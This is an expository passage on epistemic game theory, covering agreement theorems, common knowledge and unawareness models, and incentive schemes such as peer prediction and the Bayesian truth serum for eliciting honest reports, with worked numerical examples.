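
Pawlowitsch and colleagues also study agents who keep telling each other their posteriors over a noisy channel. If the variance of the noise never exceeds v, the expected squared difference between their final opinions is at most 2√(v·Var(X)), where Var(X) is the prior variance of X, the quantity they are estimating. For S the prior variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, then v is 0.0001 and the bound is 0.0098, so the typical difference is at most about 0.1, ten times the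 standard deviation of the noise. Halving this limit requires reducing that standard deviation to a quarter. The bound is this large because the theorem assumes nothing about the noise except its variance, so it covers a channel that adds the same error every time. If the errors were independent and averaged zero, the agents could remove them by averaging many announcements.

### Global games

Economists use global games, in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error, to predict which of several equilibria players will choose. Suppose a joint repair earns each agent θ, repairing alone earns θ − 1, and leaving the weld alone earns 0. If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, both repairing and both leaving are equilibria. Now suppose each agent sees θ with a tiny independent error, and all values of θ are about equally likely beforehand. Let both agents repair when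 their reading is above some cut-off k. An agent whose reading is exactly k thinks the other's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so repairing is worth k − 1/2. The agent must be indifferent at the cut-off, so k is 1/2. A longer argument shows that this is the only equilibrium, starting from the values of θ where one action is best whatever the other agent does and working inwards. When θ is 0.4, both leave the weld alone, however small the errors are, although both would gain from repairing it together. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used such a model in 1998 to find a unique equilibrium in self-fulfilling currency attacks.

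### Whether people need common knowledge

Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, call common knowledge necessary for "perfect co-ordination". The foreman's messages show that agents can coordinate without it if they accept an occasional failure. The philosopher Harvey Lederman goes further in his dissertation, *Uncommon Knowledge*, arguing that common knowledge and common belief do little to explain social behaviour.

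Nobody consciously thinks through endless levels of knowledge, so those who believe that people have common knowledge argue that it best explains what people do. Lederman tests this argument on the two generals. He thinks it would be absurd for them to exchange seventeen messages during the night and then stay in camp because seventeen were not enough, and that real generals would attack. If so, either common knowledge is much easier to get than one would think from the story, or people can coordinate without it. Lederman defends the second view.

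The induction in the electronic mail game has a similar weakness, because it assumes that Ann and Ben are certain of each other's rationality, certain of that certainty, and so on. A modest doubt about how far the other person will carry the reasoning is enough to stop it. Suppose Ann gives probability 0.4 to Ben being a simple type who repairs as soon as any message reaches him, and the rest to his being a careful type who waits for two. Once she has received one confirmation, she puts the probability that he repairs at 0.474 + 0.526 × 0.4 = 0.684. This is above 2/3, so she repairs. After two messages, the careful Ben knows that she has had a confirmation, so he repairs too.

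In Lederman's main argument, people see something in plain view and act as common knowledge is supposed to make them act, although they cannot have common knowledge of it. Suppose, for illustration, that Ann and Ben each measure a long crack to a tenth of a millimetre, with errors of up to one millimetre either way, and both read 300 millimetres. Ann cannot exclude a true length of 299 and a reading of 298 by Ben, who in that case could not exclude a length of 297. Each further step of this reasoning lowers the possible length by another two millimetres. Ann and Ben therefore have 145 levels of mutual knowledge that the crack is longer than 10 millimetres, but not a 146th.

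Common p-belief does not help much here. If all lengths and all errors are equally likely, an inspector gives only probability 0.524 that the other's reading is at least as high as their own. Suppose repairing a crack of 10 millimetres or less is always a waste, and otherwise the payoffs are those in the table. An inspector with the lowest reading at which anyone repairs would expect help with probability at most 0.524, and would lose by repairing. So there can be no such reading, and two rational inspectors leave even a crack of 30 centimetres alone, though real inspectors would obviously repair it.

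A defender of common knowledge can reply that real inspectors do not think in tenths of a millimetre. They see "a long crack", and as with the screens that stop counting, coarser categories can bring back common belief or even common knowledge. Robert Stalnaker offers another defence, arguing that infinitely many tacit beliefs are no burden. For every x above 2,000, a person believes that nobody weighs more than x pounds, without thinking about each number. On his view, a belief that held for six levels and failed at the seventh would strain the mind, because the person would have to represent the odd possibility in which it fails. Lederman answers that we leave possibilities open without representing them. His own beliefs are compatible with there being exactly n stars, for every whole number n above 100 trillion, and he has never thought about most of those numbers.

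Lederman makes a similar case about conversation. Stalnaker describes the information that speakers take for granted as common belief, but Lederman argues that mutual belief, which requires only that everyone believe it, explains the linguistic evidence at least as well. He accepts that models with a great deal of common knowledge can show the structure of a situation clearly, but objects to treating them as evidence about human psychology.

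This matters for reports that nobody can check, because Ann has to predict Ben's report before she chooses her own. She may base that prediction on habit, trust or past work with him, none of which requires infinitely many levels of knowledge. In a truthful equilibrium her prediction is correct, but the definition of equilibrium does not explain how she made it.

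## From 1990: how much of the model can be given up

Every result so far, including those about nearly common knowledge, assumes a state space with a partition for each agent, and requires the agents to understand this model. For example, Ann can work out what Ben knows at state 2 only because she knows how his gauge works.

If Ann isn't sure that Ben's gauge works, three states are too few, because a state must specify what each agent knows as well as what the weld is like. The modeller can split each state in two, one with a working gauge and one with a dead gauge. If Ben can tell which he has, his partition gains one cell, which contains all three states with a dead gauge. Ann's doubt about Ben's partition is now ordinary uncertainty about the state in a larger model. But Ben may not know that she has this doubt, and then the states need splitting again. Aumann asked whether this ever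 stops, or whether every model needs a further model to describe what the agents know about it.

### States made of sentences

Aumann answered in notes he circulated in 1989 and published in revised form in 1999. He built the states out of plain sentences, like "the weld has a crack", and longer ones formed from them with "not", "and", "Ann knows that" and "Ben knows that". A state is a list that contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation, and is consistent under the S5 rules. Two states lie in the same cell of Ben's partition if they contain the same sentences beginning "Ben knows that". Ann then seems to need only to understand what "Ben knows that" means to know Ben's partition, so Aumann concluded that the partitions are common knowledge.

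In *How canonical is the canonical model?* (1999), Aviad Heifetz accepts that Ann must understand the words, but denies that this determines the partitions. Every sentence is finite, so it describes only finitely many levels of knowledge, and Ann might learn something about all the levels at once. In his construction, an infinite string of 0s and 1s describes each agent. Ann's first digit is 1 if she knows whether there is a crack, and each later digit is 1 if she knows the digit one place earlier in Ben's string. Ben's string works the same way. If Ann then learns whether the digits of Ben's that she cannot see are all the same from some point on, her cell splits in two. Every sentence still keeps its truth value in every state, because no finite number of digits decides what she learned. The number of pairs of partitions that fit the sentences equals the number of sets of real numbers.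 Heifetz therefore calls common knowledge of the partitions an "informal but meaningful meta-assumption", which the modeller has to add.

Probabilities are easier to handle than knowledge. In 1967 and 1968 Harsanyi introduced types. An agent's type determines its probabilities for the facts and for the other agents' types. Ben's type "gauge still" assigns probability 0.533 to the weld being sound and Ann's dye showing nothing, and 0.467 to the weld having a shallow crack and Ann's dye showing it. One can use such probabilities to calculate what Ben believes about Ann's beliefs about his beliefs, and so on to any level. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a universal space of this kind in 1985, in which the states themselves determine everyone's beliefs. Heifetz traces the difference between probability and knowledge to the rules of probability. The probabilities of events at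 every finite level also determine the probability of an event such as "Ben's unseen digits are eventually all the same", but knowledge at the finite levels doesn't determine whether Ann knows it.

Heifetz and Dov Samet found that adding levels beyond all the finite ones can close this gap for any single partition model without duplicate states, but not for all such models at once. Wherever the modeller stops, some models need more levels for a full description, so no universal space for knowledge exists. A modeller can still write down a good model of the weld, but cannot justify its partitions by pointing to a space that contains every possible model.

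### Agents who overlook their own ignorance

Samet (1990), in *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree*, also made states out of lists, but imposed only one rule of logic on them: for each proposition, a state contains either it or its negation, but not both. A state t is possible for an agent at s if everything the agent knows at s is true at t. An agent's sets of possible states form a partition if the agent obeys three of the S5 rules: whatever they know is true, they know that they know it, and they know when they do not know something.

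The last rule is hard to defend for agents with limited minds. Suppose an agent can know only propositions up to some level of complexity, and that adding "not" or "the agent knows that" never makes a proposition simpler. If a proposition is above the limit, the agent doesn't know it. The statement that they don't know it is also above the limit, so they don't know that either. The rule that agents know what they know can still hold under the same limit if "I know that I know it" is no more complex than "I know it".

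Samet proved that the agreement theorem holds without the rule about ignorance. Without that rule, one set of possible states can contain another, as with Crescenzi's Bob, who considers only state 1 possible at state 1 but both states possible at state 2. Suppose Bob's posterior for some event is q at both states. The event has probability q given {1} and given {1, 2}, so it also has probability q given {2}, if state 2 has positive prior probability. Subtracting the smaller sets from the larger ones in this way leaves non-overlapping pieces. The event has probability q given each piece, so Aumann's sum works for them.

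The rule that agents know what they know matters more, as Lederman shows in *Uncommon Knowledge*. Clarisse looks at a distant rectangle and cannot distinguish heights or widths that differ by less than 0.6 centimetres. The rectangle is one of six, all equally likely: 10 × 10, 10 × 11, 10.5 × 10.5, 11 × 10.5, 11.5 × 10 or 11.5 × 11 centimetres. The third and fourth are "inner" and the others are "outer". If she sees an outer rectangle, she can't rule out that one or one inner one. If she sees an inner rectangle, she can't rule out either inner one or two of the outer ones. Her probability for "outer" is therefore always 1/2. Walter sees nothing, so his is always 2/3. They share a prior, everything Clarisse knows is true, and their different posteriors are common knowledge. Clarisse breaks the rule when she sees the 10 × 10 rectangle, because she knows it is not the 11 × 10.5 one but doesn't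 know that she knows this. For all she can tell, she is looking at the 10.5 × 10.5 rectangle, in which case she couldn't rule out the 11 × 10.5 one. Lederman also found that an agreement theorem without partitions, which Geanakoplos claimed in 1989, is false as stated.

The theorem does not need probabilities. Jonathan Cave in 1983 and Michael Bacharach in 1985 replaced the posterior with any shared rule that turns information into an action, provided it obeys a sure-thing principle, meaning that if the rule gives the same action for two non-overlapping events, it also gives that action for their union. Agents with partitions who follow such a rule, and have common knowledge of each other's actions, must take the same action. Lederman warns that sensible rules can violate the principle. For example, someone who knew which candidate would win an election would bet on that candidate, whichever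 it was, but without that knowledge they should refuse to bet if the odds match their own probabilities and the bookmaker charges a fee.

### Perfect logicians

Under the S5 rules, every agent knows all logical truths and everything that follows from what it knows, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. A truth of arithmetic, such as that 8,633 is 89 times 97, holds at every state, so its event is the whole state space and every agent knows it. The same event also represents "the weld has a crack or it does not". The model therefore cannot represent an agent who knows one of these truths and not the other.

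Samet's agreement theorem holds even for agents who know no tautologies. This relaxes the model less than it seems to, because Samet still gives each agent the posterior that results from ruling out every state in which something the agent knows is false, and an agent who cannot draw conclusions might fail to identify those states. The theorem also does not cover two people who disagree about a calculation because one of them made a mistake.

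### Possibilities that nobody has considered

Someone may also fail to know something because it has never crossed their mind. Suppose Ann has never thought of corrosion inside the weld. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini argued that no standard state space can describe her. They proposed three axioms:

- *plausibility*: an agent who is unaware of an event does not know it, and does not know that they do not know it;
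- *KU introspection*: an agent never knows that they are unaware of a particular event;
- *AU introspection*: an agent who is unaware of an event is unaware of being unaware of it.

If agents also know whatever holds at every state, unawareness becomes impossible. If Ann is unaware of corrosion, then by AU introspection she is unaware of U, the event that she is unaware of corrosion. By plausibility, she does not know that she does not know U. But by KU introspection, she does not know U at any state. "Ann does not know U" therefore holds at every state, so she knows it, which is a contradiction.

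Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper answered with several state spaces instead of one, an approach that *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023) describes as predominant. One space might describe only cracks, and a richer one both cracks and corrosion. The true state belongs to the richer space, but all the states Ann considers possible belong to the poorer one, which does not describe corrosion. "Corroded or not corroded" covers only the richer space, so she does not know even that. The proof above fails at its last step. "Ann does not know U" holds throughout the richer space, but it has no meaning in the poorer one, so Ann does not know it. The modeller still lists every possibility, but no longer assumes that the agents could do the same.

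Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, think that one space may be enough. Some states in a model are real, meaning that they stand for situations the modeller wants to describe, while others only represent what an agent leaves open. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's arguments support their axioms at real states, but their proof uses the axioms at every state. To represent Ann as not knowing that she does not know U, a modeller normally includes a state that she leaves open and in which she knows U. That state violates KU introspection, but it need not describe anything that could happen to her. Fritz and Lederman construct a three-state model with one real state, where all three axioms hold and the agent is unaware of an event.

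They then prove a different impossibility that needs only the real state. Suppose an agent who is aware of "not E" is aware of E, and an agent who is aware of "E and F" is aware of both. Let Ann be aware of some event E. E is the overlap of E with the whole state space, so she is aware of the whole space, and therefore of its complement, the empty event. The empty event is also the overlap of itself with any event F, so she is aware of F too, which means that an agent who is aware of any event is aware of every event.

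Fritz and Lederman reject the assumption about "and" for some kinds of awareness. Attending to something differs from having the concepts needed to think of it. In the Sherlock Holmes story, the inspector can think about a dog that did nothing in the night, but doesn't attend to it until Holmes brings it up. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) also questions the 1998 axioms and stresses the difference between awareness of an event and awareness of a sentence. That difference matters for the last proof, which works only because a set of states doesn't record the words used to describe it.

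### Assumptions that become common knowledge

Every agent in a standard model knows whatever holds at every state, and knows that the others know it. Any assumption the modeller imposes at every state is therefore common knowledge among the agents, even if the modeller did not intend this. Lederman argues in *Uncommon Knowledge* that Aumann's theorem owes much of its force to this side effect.

One of his examples has six equally likely states. Ann's cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, Ben's are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, and the event is {1, 6}. Ann's posterior is always 1/3, and Ben's is 1/2 at states 1 and 2. At the other states Ben's posterior should be 1/4, but suppose he would mistakenly arrive at 1/2. If the true state is 1, both have updated correctly from the same prior, and they have common knowledge of that prior and of their posteriors, but they still disagree. Ann cannot exclude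 state 3, where Ben would have made a mistake, so it is not common knowledge that he updates correctly.

Lederman gets the same result when agents have common knowledge that they share a prior but not of which prior it is. The result also holds if one agent merely suspects that the other has a false belief. Suppose Ben is certain at every state of a model that there is a crack, while Ann thinks he may be wrong. If there is a crack, neither believes anything false, yet they can have common belief of their different probabilities.

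This weakens a popular argument against the common prior, which Stephen Morris called perhaps the most compelling one. The argument is that people with a common prior could not publicly disagree, but apparently rational people do so all the time. Lederman replies that public disagreement shows only that at least one of the model's assumptions is false. Those assumptions also include common knowledge of the prior, of correct updating, and of the agents' knowing what they know and having no false beliefs. The false assumption need not be the common prior, though his reply does not show that people do share one.

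Some economists treat the common prior as a test of consistency instead of a claim about where beliefs come from. Yossi Feinberg showed in 2000 that, under certain conditions, a group's beliefs fit a common prior exactly when no outsider can make a sure profit by trading with its members. Suppose again that Ann and Ben have priors of 0.60 and 0.30 for a crack. An outsider can charge Ann 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if there is a crack, and buy the same ticket from Ben for 0.40. Ann and Ben each expect to gain 0.10, and the outsider gains 0.10 for certain. This trading test makes the common prior assumption easier to check, but real people are often open to such trades, and some payment schemes for reports try to avoid the assumption.

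### Conditional probabilities in place of prior and partition

Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, replace both the prior and the partition. Each agent has a family of conditioning events, which are the pieces of information it might receive, and a separate probability measure for each event, which gives that event probability 1. The measures satisfy a chain rule. If E lies inside F and F inside G, then the probability of E given G is the probability of F given G times the probability of E given F. The family covers the state space and contains all unions and non-empty overlaps of its members, but it need not contain complements, so its smallest members need not form a partition. At each state, the agent uses the measure for the smallest conditioning event that contains the state, and is *certain* of every event that has probability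 1 under that measure.

This apparatus can handle information that the agent had thought impossible, where Bayes' rule with a single prior would require dividing by zero. It also creates a new way to disagree, as their four-state example shows. Ann and Ben both have partitions, and they share a common prior because both are initially certain that the true state is d. The event of interest is {b}.

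| True state | Ann learns | Ann is then certain of | Her probability for {b} | Ben learns | Ben is then certain of | His probability for {b} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | {a, d} | d | 0 | {a, b, c} | c | 0 |
| b | {b, c} | b | 1 | {a, b, c} | c | 0 |
| c | {b, c} | b | 1 | {a, b, c} | c | 0 |
| d | {a, d} | d | 0 | {d} | d | 0 |

Suppose the true state is b or c. Ann is certain that it is b and Ben is certain that it is c, so both are certain that it is in {b, c}. This is true in both states, so each is certain that the other is certain of it, and so on without end. Ann also gives {b} probability 1 in both states while Ben gives it probability 0, so they are commonly certain that they disagree completely about {b}.

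Yang and Brandenburger prove that this cannot happen under three conditions:

- *Certainty reflection*: an agent who gives an event probability q is certain of doing so.
- *1-closedness*: if an agent gives probability 1 to a smaller event inside one of its conditioning events, the smaller event is a conditioning event as well.
- *Local consistency*: at the true state, take the smallest event containing it that belongs to both agents' families. Given that event, both agents have the same probabilities.

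The example meets two of them. An agent with a partition always satisfies certainty reflection, and the only event in both families is the whole state space, conditional on which both agents are certain of d. But the example fails 1-closedness, because Ann reasons as if she had learned {b} when her information is {b, c}.

The proof adapts Aumann's. If the two posteriors are common certainty, certainty reflection and 1-closedness ensure that they are constant across H, the smallest shared event containing the true state. H is a union of Ann's smallest conditioning events, and the event of interest has probability q₁ given each of them. These conditioning events may overlap, but each overlap is a union of smaller ones, and the probability given each of those is also q₁. Summing over the conditioning events and subtracting what is counted twice gives q₁ as Ann's probability given H. The same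 steps give q₂ for Ben, and local consistency makes q₁ and q₂ equal.

If 1-closedness fails, one can restore it by adding the missing events, with their unions and overlaps, until nothing new appears. In the example one round is enough. Ann can then condition on {b}, {c} or {d} alone, and Ben on any non-empty event. Both now give {b} probability 1 at state b and 0 at the other three. This repair is drastic, because Ann used to be wrongly certain of b at state c, and with the larger family she in effect learns that she is at c. It also reveals a conflict that did not show in the smaller families. Both families now contain {b, c}, and given that event Ann is certain of b and Ben of c. Yang and Brandenburger therefore require local consistency in the enlarged families, not just in the original ones.

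Local consistency is a much weaker requirement than a common prior. In another of their examples, Ann is initially certain that the state is a or b, and Ben is certain that it is c or d, so their priors differ. But given {a, b}, each thinks a and b are equally likely. When both learn {a, b}, they are commonly certain that each gives {a} probability 1/2.

Yang and Brandenburger do not know whether their theorem holds without certainty reflection. They also leave the infinite case open, because the proof relies on smallest conditioning events. Every version still requires a finite list of states that somebody has written down, together with each agent's probabilities for every piece of information it might receive.

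### Outcomes in place of states

In quantum theory it is controversial whether a measurement reveals something that was already there, so there may be no list of underlying states for Ann's and Ben's partitions to divide. *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (Cepollaro and Di Biagio, 2026) restates the theorem using only what people observe. Ann's measurement has outcome i, Ben's has outcome j, and both want to predict the outcome k of a third measurement. They share a probability p(i, j, k) for every combination, and each conditions on their own outcome. Here, common knowledge of the posteriors means that Ann gives probability 1 to Ben's having his posterior, Ben gives probability 1 to Ann's having hers, each gives probability 1 to the other's doing so, and so on.

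Let A be the set of Ann's outcomes that pass every level of this test, and B the set of Ben's. If these sets have positive probability, each has probability 1 given the other, so they occur together except in cases of probability zero. The predicted event therefore has the same probability given A as given B, and these probabilities are Ann's and Ben's posteriors. The argument doesn't depend on where p came from, so it also covers quantum measurements whose order affects the results, and even setups with no definite order of events.

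Earlier work had seemed to show that agents could agree to disagree in some theories that go beyond quantum mechanics. Cepollaro and Di Biagio point out that the agents in that work assign probabilities to the result of a measurement that nobody performed, so there is no joint distribution over actual outcomes.

Their theorem still assumes that the agents share a joint distribution over all three outcomes and update it by Bayes' rule. The basic proof also assumes finitely many outcomes. They note that the combinations of outcomes can serve as an effective state space. Each of Ann's cells then contains all the combinations that share one of her outcomes. For the weld, the combinations with positive probability are "no stain, gauge still, no crack", "stain, gauge still, crack" and "stain, gauge reacts, crack", which are the original three states under other names. The theorem therefore drops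 a claim about what the states are, but still needs a list of them and a common prior.

The result may fail where no joint distribution exists. In the Wigner's friend thought experiment, one physicist measures a particle in a sealed laboratory, while another, outside, treats the whole laboratory, including the first physicist, as a quantum system. Some physicists doubt that both physicists' results can count as facts for everyone. If they cannot, there may be no single joint distribution p for the two to share.

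## 2004 to 2012: paying for truthful reports that nobody can check

To pay two people for honest reports when the truth never comes out, a designer also needs a joint distribution over what they will observe. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser 2004, published in *Management Science* in 2005) showed how to set such payments. Its examples were people who rate restaurants, research proposals or sellers on eBay. These raters may skip the work because only others benefit from it, or hold back a bad review out of kindness or fear of retaliation.

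Their method, peer prediction, pays an agent by how well its report predicts another agent's report.

1. Each rater privately reports a signal, meaning what they observed.
2. For each rater, the designer picks another rater as the peer.
3. The designer knows the information structure, and uses Bayes' rule to work out what someone with the reported signal should expect the peer to have observed. This becomes the rater's forecast.
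4. The designer pays the rater for that forecast by a strictly proper scoring rule, with the peer's report in place of the truth.

Suppose an item is good with probability 0.9. A rater sees "high" with probability 0.8 if the item is good and 0.3 if it is bad, independently of the other raters, so the overall probability of seeing "high" is 0.75. A rater who sees "high" now believes the item is good with probability 0.96, and that a peer saw "high" with probability 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.78. For a rater who sees "low", these probabilities are 0.72 and 0.66. The squared-error score from the first section, 1 − (r − x)², gives the following payments.

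| Rater's report | Forecast of "high" | Payment if the peer says "high" | Payment if the peer says "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "high" | 0.78 | 0.952 | 0.392 |
| "low" | 0.66 | 0.884 | 0.564 |

A rater who has seen "low" and expects an honest peer earns 0.66 × 0.884 + 0.34 × 0.564 = 0.776 on average by reporting "low", and 0.761 by reporting "high". The gain from honesty is (0.78 − 0.66)² = 0.0144, and it is the same for a rater who has seen "high". Honest reporting is therefore the strict best reply to an honest peer, though the margin is small.

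If the designer paid 1 whenever two reports matched, a rater who had seen "low" would match an honest peer with probability 0.34 by telling the truth and 0.66 by lying. Every rater would say "high", and the designer would learn nothing. Miller and colleagues give the example of a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller whose record is excellent. The buyer still expects the next buyer to have a good experience, so a reward for agreement would lead the buyer not to report the bad one.

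### When one signal predicts another

The method works only if different signals lead to different beliefs about the peer's signal, a condition Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. They show that when different qualities produce signals with different probabilities, this condition fails only by numerical coincidence.

Ann and Ben meet the condition when they inspect the weld. Ann gives probability 0.417 to Ben's gauge having moved if her dye shows a crack, and 0 if it doesn't, so misreporting would cost her 0.417², or 0.174. Ben gives probability 1 to Ann having seen a crack if his gauge moves, and 0.467 if it doesn't, so misreporting would cost him 0.533², or 0.284. If the designer knows how both instruments work, he or she can give Ann and Ben each a strict incentive to be honest without anybody cutting open the weld.

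The two alloy inspectors do not meet this condition, because their observations are independent. Whichever rod Ann has, she assigns probability 1/2 to Ben's plate being alloy A, so no payment based on his report can reward her for telling the truth about her rod. Together they know whether the joint will hold, but peer prediction cannot give them an incentive to reveal it.

### Paying for effort

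A rater gains even less from looking at the item than from reporting honestly. A rater who does not look gives probability 0.75 to the peer having seen "high", does best by saying "high", and earns 0.8116 on average. A rater who looks and reports honestly earns 0.8152 on average. The difference is only 0.0036 because looking changes the report in a quarter of cases.

Multiplying every payment by the same number keeps the incentive to be honest and raises the reward for looking. If looking takes ten cents' worth of effort, the designer must pay about $28 per point of the score. The designer can subtract a fixed sum from every payment, but if no payment may be negative, the average report still costs nearly $12.

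Miller and colleagues compare three standard scoring rules and find no clear reason to prefer one in general, but the choice of payments can matter a great deal in a particular case. In this example, "high" is three times as common as "low", so the designer could pay $1.12 when both raters say "high" and three times as much when both say "low". Honest reporting is still strictly best, looking is still worth just over ten cents, and the average report costs about 94 cents.

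With at least three raters, the designer can also run the scheme without outside money by charging each rater's payment to another rater whose report does not affect it. Some raters then lose money, so the designer may need to collect deposits in advance. Larger payments can also outweigh an outside interest, such as the wish to praise a friend's restaurant, if the designer knows roughly how much that interest is worth.

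When raters report one after another, the designer can score each report on how well it predicts the next. But the last rater has no later report to predict, and so no reason to be honest. The rater before then has no reliable peer to be scored against, and the same problem carries back to the first rater. Miller and colleagues solve this by keeping the last three reports secret until all three are in, and scoring those raters against each other in a ring.

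### What the raters and the designer must know

Raters do not have to calculate anything, but they must trust the designer's calculation, and that calculation must match their own beliefs. Miller and colleagues therefore assume that the raters share a prior and have common knowledge of how signals depend on quality. The designer must also know both.

A pessimistic rater might think the item is good with probability 0.5 and otherwise agree with the designer. After seeing "high", she puts the probability that her peer also saw "high" at 0.664. The designer lets her choose between only two forecasts, 0.78 by reporting "high" and 0.66 by reporting "low". The second is much closer to her belief, so she reports "low", even though she saw "high" and would willingly have given her true forecast.

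Raters may also misreport when they know more than the designer asks for. Suppose an economist on a review panel judges a proposal and can also guess what the panel's computer scientists will think of it. If the designer asks only for her own judgement, she may report whatever brings the designer's forecast of their ratings closer to her guess. Miller and colleagues suggest asking each rater for enough separate ratings, such as one from each discipline's point of view, that nothing else she knows would help predict a peer's ratings.

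They also suggest that the designer estimate the prior from past ratings. In 2012, Witkowski and Parkes objected in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* that this is circular. If people rated honestly without the scheme, it is unnecessary, and if they did not, their ratings are a poor guide to the prior.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which he published in the journal Science in 2004, works without the designer knowing the prior. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question and also predict what share of the others will choose each answer. An answer then earns

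log (share of respondents who gave it / average predicted share),

where the average is the geometric mean, which multiplies n predictions together and takes the nth root. The score is positive when an answer is more common than the respondents predicted. In the full scheme, a proper scoring rule also pays them for accurate predictions.

Suppose thousands of raters, all honest, inspect the item in the earlier example. Those who see "high" predict that 78 per cent will say "high", and those who see "low" predict that 66 per cent will.

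| True quality | Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | "high" | 0.80 | 0.754 | 0.059 |
| good | "low" | 0.20 | 0.240 | −0.182 |
| bad | "high" | 0.30 | 0.694 | −0.839 |
| bad | "low" | 0.70 | 0.298 | 0.853 |

A rater who has seen "low" still thinks the item is good with probability 0.72. On average, this rater earns 0.72 × (−0.182) + 0.28 × 0.853 = 0.107 by saying "low" and −0.193 by saying "high", so telling the truth is better even though the rater expects to be in the minority. A rater who has seen "high" earns an average of 0.023 by saying so and −0.141 by saying "low". The designer used only the raters' answers and predictions to set the payments, not the probabilities in these calculations.

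Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain the idea with a question about whether people have exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have exaggerated think the practice is more common than other people do. They expect the average prediction to fall between their own and that of people who have not, so they expect it to be too low. They therefore expect "yes" to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than predicted. People who have not exaggerated expect the same of "no", for the same reason.

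The argument works only if people treat their own answers as evidence about others, and experiments suggest that they do. In 1977 psychologists asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Students who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be than students who were not. Many researchers called this a "false consensus" error, but Robyn Dawes later argued that it is reasonable to learn from a sample of one, even if that sample is your own answer.

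It also needs a common prior. A rater who was privately certain that the item was good would expect 0.059 for saying "high" and −0.182 for saying "low", so they would say "high" whatever they saw. If the respondents share a prior, two people with different predictions must have observed different things. Without a shared prior, respondents may think an answer is surprisingly common just because they disagree with everyone else.

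The theorem assumes a sample so large that no single answer noticeably changes the shares. With only two respondents, each person's answer makes up half of the sample. Suppose the rule divides an answer's share among the two respondents by the other respondent's prediction of that share. A rater who has seen "high" then expects a score of 0.13 for saying "high" and 0.88 for saying "low", because the rater's own answer makes the rare answer surprisingly common. Witkowski and Parkes also devised a robust version of the serum that works with as few as three respondents if there are only two possible signals.

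Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys satisfy the theorem's assumptions. People's own opinions have usually already shaped their beliefs about others' opinions, and respondents who give the same answer often make quite different predictions. They also acknowledge that honesty is only one of the game's equilibria.

### Trying out the serum

In their first experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised, and estimated how many others would recognise each. A third of the items did not exist, so the researchers could detect false claims. In the truth-serum groups, the top third of scorers won $25 each. In the control groups, a random third won the same amount, and the researchers asked everyone to be honest. Some participants in both conditions also received ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

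The serum groups claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the control participants did, and about as many real ones, even when the extra ten cents rewarded exaggeration. They also took longer, averaging 7 minutes 23 seconds compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds. The researchers scored each participant against data from earlier sessions, so no participant's answers could change the shares used to calculate their own score.

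Prelec and two colleagues used the serum in a survey that asked 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices. They received 2,155 responses, about a third of them incomplete. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not pay respondents directly and gave money to charities instead. They told one group that more truthful answers, as judged by the serum, would lead to a larger donation. The control group's donations did not depend on its answers.

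| Practice | Admitted in the control group | Admitted with the serum |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving some of a study's outcome measures out of a paper | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Leaving some of a study's conditions out of a paper | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

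Only the increases for unexpected findings and for stopping early were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for ten comparisons. The serum tended to have more effect on practices that respondents found harder to defend, but this pattern was much less certain without the question about falsified data.

The respondents also estimated how many psychologists had done each of these things, and how many of those would admit it. Combining these estimates with the admissions gave a figure of 9 per cent for falsifying data, five times the share who admitted it. A later survey of German psychologists, which asked different questions and defined prevalence differently, found that fewer than 10 per cent had left out outcome measures. An Italian replication found 47.9 per cent. The wording of the questions and the choice of population seem to matter far more than the serum, which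 changed the American figure for this practice by three points.

Nobody knows what the American psychologists had really done, so treating the higher admission rates as more accurate assumes that few people confess falsely. The survey also cannot separate the effect of the formula from that of the instructions, which did not explain the scoring but promised that it rewarded truth and linked to Prelec's article. That promise might make people more honest even if the formula did not work. Another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments is more informative because they paid participants by the serum without explaining it. Those participants claimed to recognise fewer and fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that they were learning from the payments.

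### Forecasts before and after

Witkowski and Parkes dropped the assumption of a common prior. They ask each rater to forecast the peer's signal twice, before and after the rater has seen the item. An online shop could ask a customer for the first forecast when they order a camera and for the second after they have used it.

Before looking, the pessimistic rater gives probability 0.55 to the peer having seen "high". Her forecast rises to 0.664 if she sees "high" and falls to 0.411 if she sees "low". A rater with the original prior starts at 0.75 and moves to 0.78 after "high" or 0.66 after "low". A second forecast near 0.66 could therefore come from the pessimistic rater after "high" or the other rater after "low", but the direction of the change reveals which signal the rater saw.

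The designer infers every rater's signal in this way, then uses a proper scoring rule to pay each rater according to how well both of their forecasts predict the signal inferred for their peer. A rater's own inferred signal affects only what others earn, so nobody gains by disguising it. If the peer is honest, a rater does best by reporting their real belief both times.

The designer must get the first forecast before the rater looks. Raters who gave both forecasts afterwards would do best to state their current belief twice, leaving the designer no change to interpret. The method also allows only two signals, since a forecast can only rise or fall. Allowing more would require full probability distributions, which Witkowski and Parkes think would burden users.

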